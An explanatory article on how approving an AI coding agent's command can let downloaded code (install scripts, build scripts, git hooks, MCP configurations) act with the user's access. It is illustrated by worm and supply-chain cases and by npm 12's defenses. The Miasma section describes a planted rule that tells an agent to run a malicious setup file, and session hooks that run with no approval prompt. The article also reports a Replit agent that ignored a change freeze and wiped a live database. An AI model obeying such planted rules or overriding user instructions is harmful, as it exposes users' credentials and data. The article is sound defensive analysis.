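# Approving an AI agent's command when the code it downloads decides what happens

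## What an agent asks permission for, and what then runs

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a developer's behalf. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. An ordinary program turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file or running a command in a terminal, and passes the results back to the model. Many agents ask for permission before a risky action and show the person the command. But many everyday commands in software development mainly fetch or start other code, often written by strangers, and that code determines what happens to the machine. A person can therefore read the whole command, find it sensible, and still approve something they would have refused if they had known what the code would do.

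### The request and who answers it

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a language model with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. A tool call is a request to use one of those tools, together with its arguments. For a terminal command, the tool is the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the main argument is the command text. The model proposes the call, but the surrounding program controls whether it runs. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

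When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission to run a terminal command, it shows the user a short description, the command and a few possible answers. For `npm test`, the description is "Run the test suite". The user can answer no, yes, or yes and don't ask again about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code then follows rules like this one instead of asking the user. It checks "deny" rules first, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow, and for terminal commands it compares each rule with the command text. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly has rules that allow commands, forbid them or require approval, depending on how the command begins.

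A second model can also review commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an "auto mode", the default on several of its paid plans, in which a classifier model judges most commands before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. It does not receive the results of those calls, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it directly. As a result, the classifier would not see a package's source code even if the agent had opened it before proposing to install the package.

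Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them asked the user to make decisions at least sometimes. When the agents did not ask, they tended to rely on a model reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

Once approved, a command normally runs with the user's own access. It can open any file the user can open, including saved passwords and keys, and contact any server the computer can contact. Claude Code lets a user forbid the agent to read a particular file, but Anthropic notes that this rule does not cover a script that opens the file itself. To block that, the user needs a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process and any processes it starts can read, write and contact.

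According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands on the user's own machine in a sandbox that, by default, blocks network access and allows writing only inside the current project. Installing a package requires a download, so it triggers an approval request, which goes to the user or, if the user prefers, to a reviewing model. Approval can let the command run outside the sandbox, with the user's access.

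### One install, from proposal to result

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer asks a coding agent to speed up a web service. The agent finds that the service spends much of its time parsing incoming data, and proposes to add a faster library:

`npm install @example/parser`

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript. It downloads published packages from a public registry, along with the further packages that each one needs. The authors of @example/parser wrote part of it in C++ for speed, and the package has to compile that part on the user's machine. It does so through an install script, which is code in a package that the package manager runs automatically during installation.

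Until recently, npm would have run the script automatically. Since version 12, npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. GitHub's earlier *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explained that the block also covers packages that compile native code without declaring a script, because npm starts the compilation for them. The example project therefore needs a permit. According to npm's documentation, a project keeps its permits in a field called `allowScripts`, and by default each permit covers only the version that somebody reviewed. A developer can instead write an entry with only the package's name, which also allows every future version.

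The project in the example has an entry of that looser kind. A developer on the team added it when an older version of the service used the same parser, because they were tired of renewing the permit at each update, and nobody removed it afterwards. Without this entry, npm 12 would skip the script and list the package for review.

In the legitimate release of the package, the script only compiles the C++ code. The malicious release comes from an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's publishing account. Its script compiles the same code, so the parser works, but it also reads the developer's cloud credentials from a file and sends them to an outside server. The command doesn't specify a version, so npm installs whichever release the registry currently lists as the latest.

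| Moment | What happens | What the approver has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent asks to run `npm install @example/parser` | The developer's request, the command and a short description |
| Approval | The approver says yes, and npm starts with the developer's access | The same |
| Download | npm picks the latest release and unpacks it | Nothing new: the code is on the disk, but npm does not pause for anyone to read it |
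| Script | Honest release: the script compiles the C++ code. Hostile release: it also reads the credential file and contacts the outside server | Nothing new |
| Result | npm reports success, and the agent starts using the parser | A success message, identical for both releases |

The approver decides before npm has picked a release or downloaded its code. A careful person could first look up the package in the registry, download it and read the script, and occasionally someone does. But the prompt gives them no particular reason to, since the command is short, ordinary and plainly connected to the task. Uninstalling the package later removes the parser, but the attacker still has the credentials.

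A classifier can hardly judge the command any better. By default, Anthropic's auto mode allows an agent to install dependencies that a project already declares. @example/parser is not on the project's current list, so the classifier has to assess the command against the conversation, in which the user wants a faster service and the agent proposes a faster parser.

### Calls and effects

An effect is something a running command does, such as writing a file, reading a secret, starting a process or sending data. The same call can download either the benign or the malicious release of @example/parser, but the malicious release has two additional effects: it reads the credential file and connects to the outside server.

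Call-level authorization decides permission from the tool's name, its arguments or the command text. The prompt in Claude Code works this way, and so does a rule that allows every command beginning with `npm install`. Effect-level authorization decides or enforces permission based on the effects themselves, whichever command causes them. In the example, a developer might let the install write inside the project folder and contact only the servers that npm and the compiler need, but not open credential files. The honest release could still do its work, and the hostile one could not steal those files, even if nobody had recognized it as hostile.

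*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares approved calls with their effects in practice. In one case, Claude Code set out to install the dependencies of Vite, a tool for building websites, using pnpm, an alternative to npm. The prompt showed the exact command, including an option that restricts pnpm to the versions already on record. After approval, pnpm also ran one of the project's scripts, which started a program called `simple-git-hooks`, and the installation wrote a file into the project's package folder. The researchers interpreted the approval as covering only the start of a process. Under that interpretation, the file write was a coverage gap, meaning an effect that the approval did not state.

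The Vite case involved no attack, and a developer who knows pnpm would expect an installation to write files. It is useful evidence because the gap appeared in a routine install of a well-known project. A second test by Zhang and colleagues more closely resembles the two parser releases. They prepared two copies of a small project, identical except for one build script, and ran exactly the same command, `npm run build`, in both. The first copy wrote a file. The second wrote the file and also made a network request, which the researchers had harmlessly directed back to the same computer.

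### Two other ways an approval can go wrong

Sometimes the agent picks a bad command. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts a case from July 2025 on the coding platform Replit. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a destructive migration on the live database. It wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, which the user later restored. A person who saw that exact migration beforehand could have refused it, because the requested operation was itself harmful. Hidden instructions in an email or web page can also push an agent into similarly harmful commands.

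In the parser example, the agent chose well. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows a request from the user's words to the choice of a tool and then to the tool's execution, which can go wrong even if every earlier step was sound. The paper's condition for execution, "Tool Integrity", requires that a component do only what its interface and documentation declare. An image-generation add-on would violate it if hidden code read the user's private login key and sent it to a remote server. Qu and colleagues reviewed existing defenses for general-purpose agents and found that most protect the choice of the tool call but assume the tool does what it declares. A defense that relies on this assumption has no basis for blocking `npm install @example/parser`.

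The other related problem is that the system may run something different from what the approver saw. A flawed approval screen might display one command and launch another, or circumstances might change while the request waits for an answer. The remedy in the UT Austin slides is to compute a digest (a short fingerprint) of the exact request and tie the approval to it. The program checks the digest again just before execution, and in the slides' sample code the approval expires after fifteen minutes.

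In the parser example, a fingerprint of the command would match, and the hostile script would still run. Fingerprinting the package's contents would stop npm from fetching a different release from the one the approver had looked at, but the approver would still have to find out what that release does. Zhang and colleagues also set the mismatch problem aside. They assume that the approved command is the one that runs, and ask which of its effects the approval covered.

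### What changes when an agent types the command

A developer who types `npm install @example/parser` by hand runs the same script with the same access. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the workflows they measured. The mechanism doesn't require an AI, but agents change the conditions under which people encounter it.

One change is the number of requests a person would have to answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. The figure covers requests of every kind, not just installs, so it does not show how many packages agents install compared with people.

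People also read less. Trębacz and colleagues report that users approve commands "without fully understanding the consequences", which they attribute to lack of expertise, fatigue or both. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Users probably also know less about a package when an agent chooses it. They may first see its name in the approval prompt, whereas someone who picks a package has usually at least seen its page or heard a colleague mention it.

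The approval also leaves a lasting record. When a Claude Code user approves a terminal command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, according to Anthropic. OpenAI offers an optional log in which Codex records each decision on a tool call and whether it came from the user or the configuration. Zhang and colleagues note that later policies and audits can use such records. After an installation of the hostile parser, the log would correctly show that the developer had approved `npm install @example/parser`. An investigator could easily mistake that entry for consent to everything the installation did, although nobody asked the developer about the credential file.

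## Where downloaded code gets its chance to run

The hostile parser release depends on npm to start its script. With many other developer tools, a routine command, or sometimes just opening a folder, also starts code that came with a project or one of its dependencies. The tools' designers intended this, because software often has to adapt to the machine it is installed on and developers would rather not do that work by hand every time.

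### Packages that run code during installation

Every npm package contains a file called `package.json`, which holds its name, its version, the packages it depends on and, optionally, some scripts. During installation, npm runs any scripts named `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall`. According to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), npm first installs the packages that the requested one depends on, then downloads the requested package as a compressed archive, unpacks it and runs its installation scripts. The name `preinstall` is a little misleading, because the package is already on the disk when that script runs.

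According to npm's *scripts* page, npm passes each script to the computer's ordinary shell, so a script can start a program written in any language. npm can also start a compilation without a declared script. If a package has no `preinstall` or `install` script but its main folder contains `binding.gyp`, a file that describes how to compile C or C++ code, npm starts a compilation tool called node-gyp. The @example/parser package could have used this route instead.

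*npms defaults are bad* (2026) observes that the few packages that need install scripts are mostly like the parser, with C or C++ parts to compile. OpenSourceMalware's *How Malware Abuses NPM Lifecycle Scripts and VS Code Tasks* adds other legitimate uses, such as unpacking the right executable for the user's operating system or creating a link that lets the user start a tool by typing its name. Cypress, a program for testing websites, has long used its install script to download the main application, which is too large to include comfortably in the package. npm discourages most of these uses, and its documentation accepts `preinstall` and `install` scripts only for compilation that has to happen on the target machine.

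Fewer packages now need an install script even to compile code. Maintainers can compile their code in advance for each common platform and publish each version as a separate package, and npm picks the one that fits. *Make install scripts opt-in*, the design proposal behind npm's new default, lists several well-known tools that have switched, including esbuild and Rollup, which bundle JavaScript files for websites. The switch removes a script, but users then get a compiled program instead of C++ source they could have read.

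npm 12's block on dependencies' install scripts does not extend to the scripts of the project in which somebody runs `npm install`. The proposal justifies this exception on the ground that a project's own scripts are under the developer's direct control. That is reasonable for a project the developer wrote, but much less so for one they downloaded from GitHub five minutes ago, and coding agents spend a good deal of time in unfamiliar projects. The Vite installation that Zhang and colleagues observed involved a script of this kind, although it ran under pnpm.

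Python packages come in two forms, wheels and source distributions. pip, the standard Python installer, installs a wheel by copying its files into place, without running any code from the package. A source distribution contains source code that pip must first turn into a wheel. pip's *Build System Interface* explains that pip uses a separate program, called a build backend, to do this. The package's `pyproject.toml` file names the backend and any other packages the build needs. pip creates a temporary environment, installs those packages there, obtains the package's metadata (such as its dependencies) and has the backend produce the wheel.

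This arrangement follows PEP 517, a standard that separates the installer from the builder. It lets package authors choose their build program, called the backend, and it allows a source install to run code from the package, the backend and anything the backend requires. The widely used backend setuptools supports build files called `setup.py`, which its *Build System Support* page states "allow for arbitrary execution". The isolation of pip's temporary build environment only keeps other Python packages from interfering with the build, so a build script can still open the user's credential file.

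The text of a `pip install` command usually doesn't show whether pip will use a wheel or build from source. Pip uses a wheel if the chosen release has one for the user's operating system and Python version, and otherwise builds from source. The same command may therefore run no package code on one laptop and a stranger's build script on another. Installing a package that has a wheel can still trigger a source build. Python's PEP 517 describes a wheel that depends on a second package available only as source, which pip then finds, downloads and builds automatically.

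A user can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents a package from running its own code during installation. The code still runs when a program imports the package. A wheel can also include a small startup file that Python processes each time it starts, so the package's code may run soon after installation.

### Code that runs during a build

Cargo is the package manager and build tool for the programming language Rust. Adding a dependency to a Rust project doesn't run any of the dependency's code. When a developer types `cargo build`, Cargo downloads the source of each dependency and compiles it. If a dependency contains a file called `build.rs`, Cargo compiles and runs that file before compiling the rest of the package. Package authors use these build scripts to compile a bundled C library, to find a library already on the machine, or to generate Rust code from a description of a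 data format. `cargo check` also runs build scripts, even though it only looks for errors and doesn't produce a finished program.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of how coding agents handle hostile setup instructions, treats `build.rs` as the counterpart of npm's `postinstall`. In both cases the agent may notice something odd and warn the user, but a warning after the command has finished cannot undo what the code did.

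Rust also has procedural macros, which are code that the compiler runs during compilation to generate more code. For example, Serde, a library for converting data, has a macro that reads the definition of a customer record and writes the code that turns such records into text and back. The macro needs only the definition to do this, but it runs as part of the compiler and has the same access, so it can also read files elsewhere on the machine or open a network connection. rust-analyzer, the usual Rust add-on for code editors, runs both procedural macros and build scripts by default so that it can understand the project. A developer who opens a Rust project and trusts it may therefore run its dependencies' code before building anything.

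Make, a build tool from the 1970s, reads a project's Makefile, which lists shell commands under named targets. `make test` runs the commands listed under `test`, after the commands for anything that `test` depends on. The name `test` is only a label that the Makefile's author chose. Make has an option to print the commands instead of running them, but even then it runs any commands that the Makefile tells it to run while reading the file.

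A coding agent may also have edited the Makefile earlier in the session. If the user let it edit files freely and required approval only for commands, a user who approves `make test` is also approving text that the agent wrote and nobody has looked at.

Docker runs software in containers, which are isolated environments with their own file systems. A Dockerfile lists the steps for building one. When `docker build` carries out these steps, each `RUN` instruction executes a command inside a temporary container. The commands usually have full administrator rights there and can use the network, but they cannot see the developer's home folder. They get the files that the developer sends with the build, normally the project folder, and any secrets that the developer deliberately passes in. If a Dockerfile installed @example/parser, the hostile script would find the cloud credentials only if somebody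 had left them in the project. The other build tools don't provide this protection. However, nearly every Dockerfile starts from an image that somebody else built, and that image can contain instructions that take effect in later builds based on it.

### Code attached to ordinary actions

Git, the standard tool for recording changes to source code, can run small programs called hooks at certain moments, such as before it saves a commit (a set of changes) or after it switches to another version of the project. Teams use hooks to check formatting or to stop someone from committing a password. Git doesn't copy hooks when a developer downloads a repository, so a stranger can't plant one just by publishing a project, but the project's install script can add hooks afterwards. `simple-git-hooks`, the program that started during the Vite installation, is made to do this. Approving the installation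 of dependencies can therefore change what `git commit` does days later.

Test tools run project code by design, sometimes earlier than users expect. pytest, the most common test tool for Python, finds tests by importing the files that contain them, which executes any top-level code in those files. This happens even when a user asks pytest only to list the tests. In JavaScript projects, `npm test` runs whatever command is under `test` in `package.json`, along with `pretest` before it and `posttest` after it if they are defined. Claude Code's description of the command, "Run the test suite", describes what people normally use it for. An attacker who controls a dependency can also use testing to run code. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) lists testing, alongside installation and normal use, as a stage at which malicious package code can start.

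Code editors can run commands when a developer opens a project. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a project can define tasks in a `tasks.json` file, and one setting makes a task start as soon as somebody opens the folder. A large project can use this to prepare a newcomer's machine. Other settings hide the output, so the task can run without anything appearing on screen. OpenSourceMalware reports that VS Code turned automatic tasks off by default in January 2026, but that people who upgraded from an older version kept their previous setting. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI have a similar feature, a hook that runs a command at the start of each session. The security company Tenable lists setting up the environment, loading credentials and checking tool versions as legitimate uses.

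Downloaded Office documents could run code long before coding agents existed. A Word or Excel file can contain a macro, which is a program stored inside the document, and some macros start when the user opens the file. Accountants use macros to combine figures or format a monthly report. A macro can also read the user's other files and start other programs. Microsoft now blocks macros by default in files from the internet.

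### Configuration that decides what a tool name means

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and most coding agents now support it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools the agent can call by name, such as one that searches documentation or queries a database. A configuration file lists each server's name with either a command that starts the server on the user's computer or the address of a server elsewhere. A project can include such a file so that everyone who works on it gets the same tools.

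An approver may see only a tool's name and arguments. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a public repository of MCP servers, in which two agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each called a documentation tool by name. The resulting records showed that the agents used the tool, but not that the call contacted a remote server. That information was in a 123-byte configuration file in the project the whole time.

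That documentation tool wasn't hostile, but someone who can edit the file can keep the server's familiar name and make the entry start a different program. The code can also change without anyone tampering with the entry. Many configurations start a local server with `npx`, a companion to npm that downloads a package if necessary and runs it. If the entry gives no version, the user can get new code after each release, much as with @example/parser. npm 12's block on install scripts does little here, because `npx` is meant to run the package's main program.

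With a remote server, the code never reaches the user's machine, so it cannot open the credential file by itself and receives only what the agent sends. But the user cannot read the code, and the server's operator can change it at any time.

The following table compares these mechanisms on a machine without a sandbox. "User's access" means the code can open any file and contact any server that the user can.

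| Mechanism | What starts the code | Who wrote it | What it can reach | Can someone read it before deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm install script | `npm install`, if the project permits the script | The package's maintainers, or whoever has taken over their account | User's access | Yes, by downloading the same release separately |
| Python source distribution | `pip install`, when no wheel fits | The package's maintainers and the authors of its build tools | User's access | Yes, but downloading it with pip may already run the build backend |
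| Python wheel | Nothing at installation; later, an import or Python's startup | The package's maintainers | The access of the program that imports it | Yes, except that compiled parts are hard to read |
| Cargo build script | `cargo build`, `cargo check` or `cargo test` | The authors of the project or of any dependency | User's access | Yes, because Cargo can download without building |
| Rust procedural macro | Compilation, and often opening the project in an editor | The authors of the project or of any dependency | User's access | Yes, in the same way |
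| Makefile | `make`, usually with a target's name | The project's authors, possibly the agent | User's access | Yes, it is already in the project |
| Dockerfile | `docker build` | The project's authors and the makers of the base image | The network and the files sent to the build | The Dockerfile, yes; the base image only with effort |
| Git hook | Committing, switching versions and similar actions | The user, a colleague or an installed tool | User's access | Yes, though it often sits in a hidden folder |
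| Test file | Running or merely listing the tests | The project's authors, possibly the agent | User's access | Yes, it is already in the project |
| Editor task or agent session hook | Opening a folder or starting a session | Anyone who can change the repository | User's access | Yes, but only in a viewer that does not run it |
| Office macro | Opening a document or clicking a button in it, once macros are enabled | The document's author | User's access | Usually, in Office's macro editor |
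| Local MCP server | The agent starting the server | The server's authors; the configuration picks the program | User's access | The configuration, yes; the program by downloading it first |
| Remote MCP server | A call to one of its tools | The server's operator | The data that the agent sends | The configuration, yes; the program, no |

### How much code one install brings in

Most entries in the last column begin with a yes, so in principle an approver could usually read the code first. The main obstacle is the amount of code. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) analyzed the dependencies of 676,539 npm packages, with data up to April 2018. They found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages, including dependencies of dependencies, and 39 maintainers, who have the right to publish new versions. JavaScript does not separate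 the privileges of packages within a program, so an indirect dependency has the same access as the library the developer chose.

Dependency counts differ a lot between languages. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten package collections. The average project had 83.7 dependencies in npm, 80.3 in Maven (the main collection for Java), 28.8 in Cargo and 10.2 in PyPI, the Python collection. The npm figure is close to the older 79 but doesn't confirm it, because Arafat also counted packages needed only to develop a project, which npm doesn't install for people who just use it. Counts also vary widely within collections. For npm the standard deviation was 134.6, so a few projects with hundreds of dependencies pull the mean up.

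A project can have many dependencies without letting many strangers run code at installation. In Arafat's sample, Java projects have nearly as many dependencies as JavaScript ones, but Maven has no equivalent of npm's dependency install scripts, so most of the Java dependency code doesn't run until the developer runs the application.

Install scripts are rare in npm. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined the latest version of 1.49 million packages from a June 2021 snapshot of the registry, after removing abandoned and unusable entries, and found install scripts in 33,249 of them, or 2.2%. The share was almost the same among 14,892 popular packages, but the 362 that used scripts averaged 34.6 million downloads in a year.

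Even at a rate of 2.2% per package, an installation of many packages can be likely to include a script. If scripts were distributed at random, a group of 80 packages would contain at least one about five times out of six. The true share of installations with a script could be much lower, because scripts cluster in packages with compiled parts. The calculation shows only that the rate for single packages isn't enough to judge whether a particular install will run somebody's script, which is what an approver needs to know.

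Zahan and colleagues also found an install script in 93.9% of 3,635 packages that npm had identified as malicious. That figure may be high partly because investigators look at install scripts first, but it is still far above 2.2%.

These counts are old, but *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) still relies on both the 2.2% and 79 figures. *Make install scripts opt-in* describes the packages that still need scripts as a small and shrinking minority but gives no new percentage.

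Packages often accept a range of versions for each dependency, so the same installation can bring in different code on different days, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. This makes it harder to review the code before approving a command. A lockfile solves this by fixing the exact versions, and usually their cryptographic hashes (fingerprints of the contents), so a reviewer can at least read the same code that npm will later run. But a package that the agent has only just proposed, like @example/parser, isn't in the lockfile yet.

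### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma combined several of these mechanisms. Worms are malicious programs that use each infected machine to spread further. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes two parallel campaigns on June 3. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks, but it published the affected repositories and the altered files so others could check its account.

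One campaign spread 57 malicious packages through npm, in at least 286 versions. The attacker put the trigger in `binding.gyp`, the file that makes npm start a compilation, so security scanners that looked only for declared install scripts missed it. npm 12, released a month later, blocks these automatic compilations too.

In the second campaign, the attacker changed source repositories on GitHub directly, without using a package. The attacker apparently had a stolen access key, although SafeDep could not confirm how the break-in began. One target was mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on websites. The attacker added a commit labeled as a dependency update, but it changed no dependencies. It added one large, disguised program and altered or created five small configuration files, each of which could start the program. The program searched the machine for keys to cloud services,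 npm and GitHub, uploaded them to public repositories the attacker had created, and used them to infect more projects.

Someone approving an agent's commands would have seen something different for each trigger:

- In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a session-start hook launched the program. The model did not propose the command, so there was no tool call to approve.
- In VS Code, a task did the same when somebody opened the folder. This worked without any AI agent.
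- For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the attacker wrote a rule in plain English that told the agent to run a setup file and presented this as a requirement of the project. An agent that obeyed would have proposed a command, and a user who had asked to approve commands could have refused it.
- In `package.json`, the attacker changed what `npm test` does. The approver would have seen only `npm test`.

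In its first account, SafeDep warns that opening an affected project in one of these tools runs the program "with no further interaction". That is too strong for some setups. VS Code had switched automatic tasks off by default in January, and in a later post, *Config Files That Run Code*, SafeDep notes that most of these tools first ask once whether the user trusts the project, though developers tend to click through without reading. A user who says yes approves every configuration file in the folder, usually before opening any of them.

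The later post also describes two triggers from other repositories in the campaign, in the configuration of Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby. With the five in mantine-datatable, there were seven ways to start the same program.

The attack put the same commit in five repositories belonging to the maintainer of mantine-datatable within 49 seconds. He lost access to his GitHub account during the incident, and his wife posted the warning for him. SafeDep found 123 repositories with the same session hooks, including an official Microsoft project, Azure/durabletask. Its search covered only each repository's main version, so the real number was probably higher.

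SafeDep's follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, reports that a new search on June 11 still found the program in 123 repositories across 56 accounts. Almost all the repositories cleaned by then had a security team.

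## Hostile install scripts and the move to block them by default

Miasma belongs to a family of worms that first appeared on npm in September 2025. Their spread and a separate attack on one of npm's most popular packages led npm to change a default it had defended for years.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

The first worm was called Shai-Hulud. According to GitHub, which owns npm, it got in through maintainers' compromised accounts and added malicious install scripts to popular packages. When somebody installed one of these packages, the script searched the machine for passwords and access keys and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository. If it found a key for publishing on npm, the worm used it to release infected versions of that person's other packages. A single install on a maintainer's laptop could therefore spread the worm to users of every package that maintainer had published.

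GitHub removed more than 500 packages after this first wave. A second wave followed in November 2025. Two security companies measured its spread: Datadog counted 796 infected packages, and Wiz found more than 25,000 affected repositories. The worm in this wave could also delete the user's home folder if it found no usable credentials. Each infected release stayed up until npm or its owner removed it, so the exposure period varied by release.

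These are counts of packages and repositories, so they don't show who ran the installs. Coding agents often install npm packages and may well have been among the victims in 2025, but that is a guess. In 2026, Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, linked Miasma to a later series of attacks called Mini Shai-Hulud. Miasma's session hooks were clearly aimed at agents, but SafeDep's count of 123 repositories containing those hooks doesn't show how often an agent session triggered one.

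### The axios compromise

axios is a JavaScript library for sending requests to web servers. It had 101 million downloads a week when, on March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of it, as Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, reported the same day.

The attacker had taken over a maintainer's npm account. The maintainer later wrote that he had been tricked; Willison had earlier guessed that a long-lived access key had leaked. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, summarizes the trick as an elaborate deception involving impersonation and a fake Slack workspace. SOCRadar's *Axios npm supply chain attack 2026* adds that the attackers staged a troubleshooting session during which malware got onto the maintainer's machine.

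The main change in the two axios releases was a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose name imitates the well-known encryption library `crypto-js`. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that this dependency downloaded and ran a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine from elsewhere. The trojan worked on several operating systems.

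According to Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise*, the attacker first published a clean copy of `plain-crypto-js`, without an install script, about 18 hours before the attack. Some security scanners flag releases that depend on a brand-new package, and the clean copy gave this one a short history. The attacker published the malicious version at 23:59 UTC on March 30 and the first bad axios release 22 minutes later. npm removed that release after about three and a half hours and the other bad axios release after just under three.

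Nobody can work out the number of infected machines from the download figure. At an even rate, 101 million downloads a week is about two million in three and a half hours, but that includes every version of axios, and projects with a lockfile would normally have kept an older one. The malware also made a later count harder. The United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that anyone who inspects the installed `plain-crypto-js` folder afterwards will find a clean `package.json` with no install script. As with Shai-Hulud, it is reasonable to suppose that agents installed some of the bad releases, but there is no documented case.

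### Install instructions for packages that nobody owned

A finding from August 2026 documents agents installing software. Many software companies now put a file called `llms.txt` on their websites, a short product guide for AI systems that often includes the exact install command. Researchers at Pandex, an Israeli security startup, collected these files from 6,214 live domains and looked for install instructions that named a package or web domain nobody had registered.

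Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers found such names on 120 sites. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* counts 237 references, which is consistent because one site can have several. The two accounts also give different numbers of files, 8,265 and 8,565, perhaps because of a typing error. Some of the names had never existed, and others had belonged to products since renamed or abandoned. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also lists the possibility that an AI system wrote the documentation and invented the name.

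The researchers registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages under them that did nothing but report back when they ran. The first report arrived after four minutes. Within an hour, one had come from a Fortune 500 company, and over time a few dozen more came from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded the chain of programs that had led to each install. These records included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

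This is good evidence that coding agents inside real companies installed packages from strangers. We don't know how many of the few dozen installs came from agents, and we can't tell from a chain of programs whether a person approved the command. A Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, describes a laboratory test that adds some evidence. The researchers tried five configurations of leading models with two agent programs and gave them tasks that mentioned only a vendor's name. In some runs the agent looked up the vendor's documentation by itself, found the install instruction and installed the unregistered package.

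Clerk, a company that provides login systems for websites, had documentation for agents that included an `npx` command naming one of its own tools. On a machine without the tool, `npx` looks for a package of that name on npm, where a stranger had already registered one that sent information about the machine to an outside server. Clerk has since changed the instruction to name the official package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`.

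Security advice usually tells people to check an unfamiliar package against the vendor's documentation. Here, the command would have passed that check. An approver would have had to notice that the vendor did not own the package name, which few people would think to check. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes an earlier, harmless case in which an `npx` command for a nonexistent package spread through instruction files for agents. Aikido's researcher registered the name before anyone else could. He notes that `npx` prompts users before downloading a new package, but most people just type "y".

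Limiting which packages an agent can install would have stopped these installs. *Package security defenses for AI agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends that an agent's configuration list the registries and groups of packages it may use, as many companies already do for their automated builds. An agent limited to its company's private registry and a few vetted public packages couldn't have fetched a package whose name someone had registered that morning. It could have added @example/parser only if someone had first put it on the list.

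### What npm 12 blocks

npm had considered a worm like Shai-Hulud long before it appeared. In 2016, after a security researcher pointed out that install scripts could spread one, npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* explained how to turn the scripts off but left them on by default. npm believed that "the utility of having installation scripts is greater than the risk of worms", and said it would keep the tradeoff under review.

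Ten years later, GitHub called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). npm 12, released in July 2026, stopped running them by default. GitHub explains in a summary of its recent defenses that attackers used install scripts for speed, because a script can steal credentials immediately, while malicious code elsewhere in a package has to wait until someone runs it.

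The new version blocks several things unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's announcement:

- `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts in dependencies, including dependencies of dependencies.
- The automatic `binding.gyp` compilation that Miasma used.
- `prepare` scripts, which normally build a package from its source, when the dependency comes from a Git repository or a local folder instead of the registry.
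- Any dependency that npm would have to fetch from a Git repository or from an ordinary web address. npm refuses to fetch these at all.

The rule for Git repositories closes a gap in an older protection, an npm option that ignores all install scripts. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency from a Git repository could get around this option by including its own npm settings file that replaced the Git program npm was about to run.

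To allow a script, a developer runs `npm install-scripts approve` with the package's name. npm writes the permit into the project's `package.json`, so colleagues who download the project get it too. By default the permit covers only one version, such as `canvas@1.2.3`, so unlike the parser project's name-only entry, it needs renewing after each update. A refusal always applies to the package's name, so it covers every future version. It also remains in force after `approve --all`, which approves every script still waiting for review.

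Pinning each approval to a version is the best part of this design, because an old approval does not cover a new release published by an attacker who has taken over an account. But npm cannot check whether the person who approved version 1.2.3 opened the script, and `approve --all` makes it easy to approve scripts without opening them.

Some installs have no project file where npm could store an approval. These include programs that a user installs for the whole machine and programs that `npx` downloads to run once. For these, the user lists the allowed packages in the command or in a personal settings file. The examples in npm's documentation give package names without versions.

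Many developers don't have the new default yet. Most people get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts* notes that Node.js releases up to version 26 come with npm 11. Recent versions of npm 11 list the install scripts that nobody has reviewed, but still run them. A project can block these scripts without upgrading. In one proposal, WordPress developers paused their move to npm 12 and instead configured npm 11 to refuse every dependency's install script, and to stop the installation if it finds one that nobody has reviewed.

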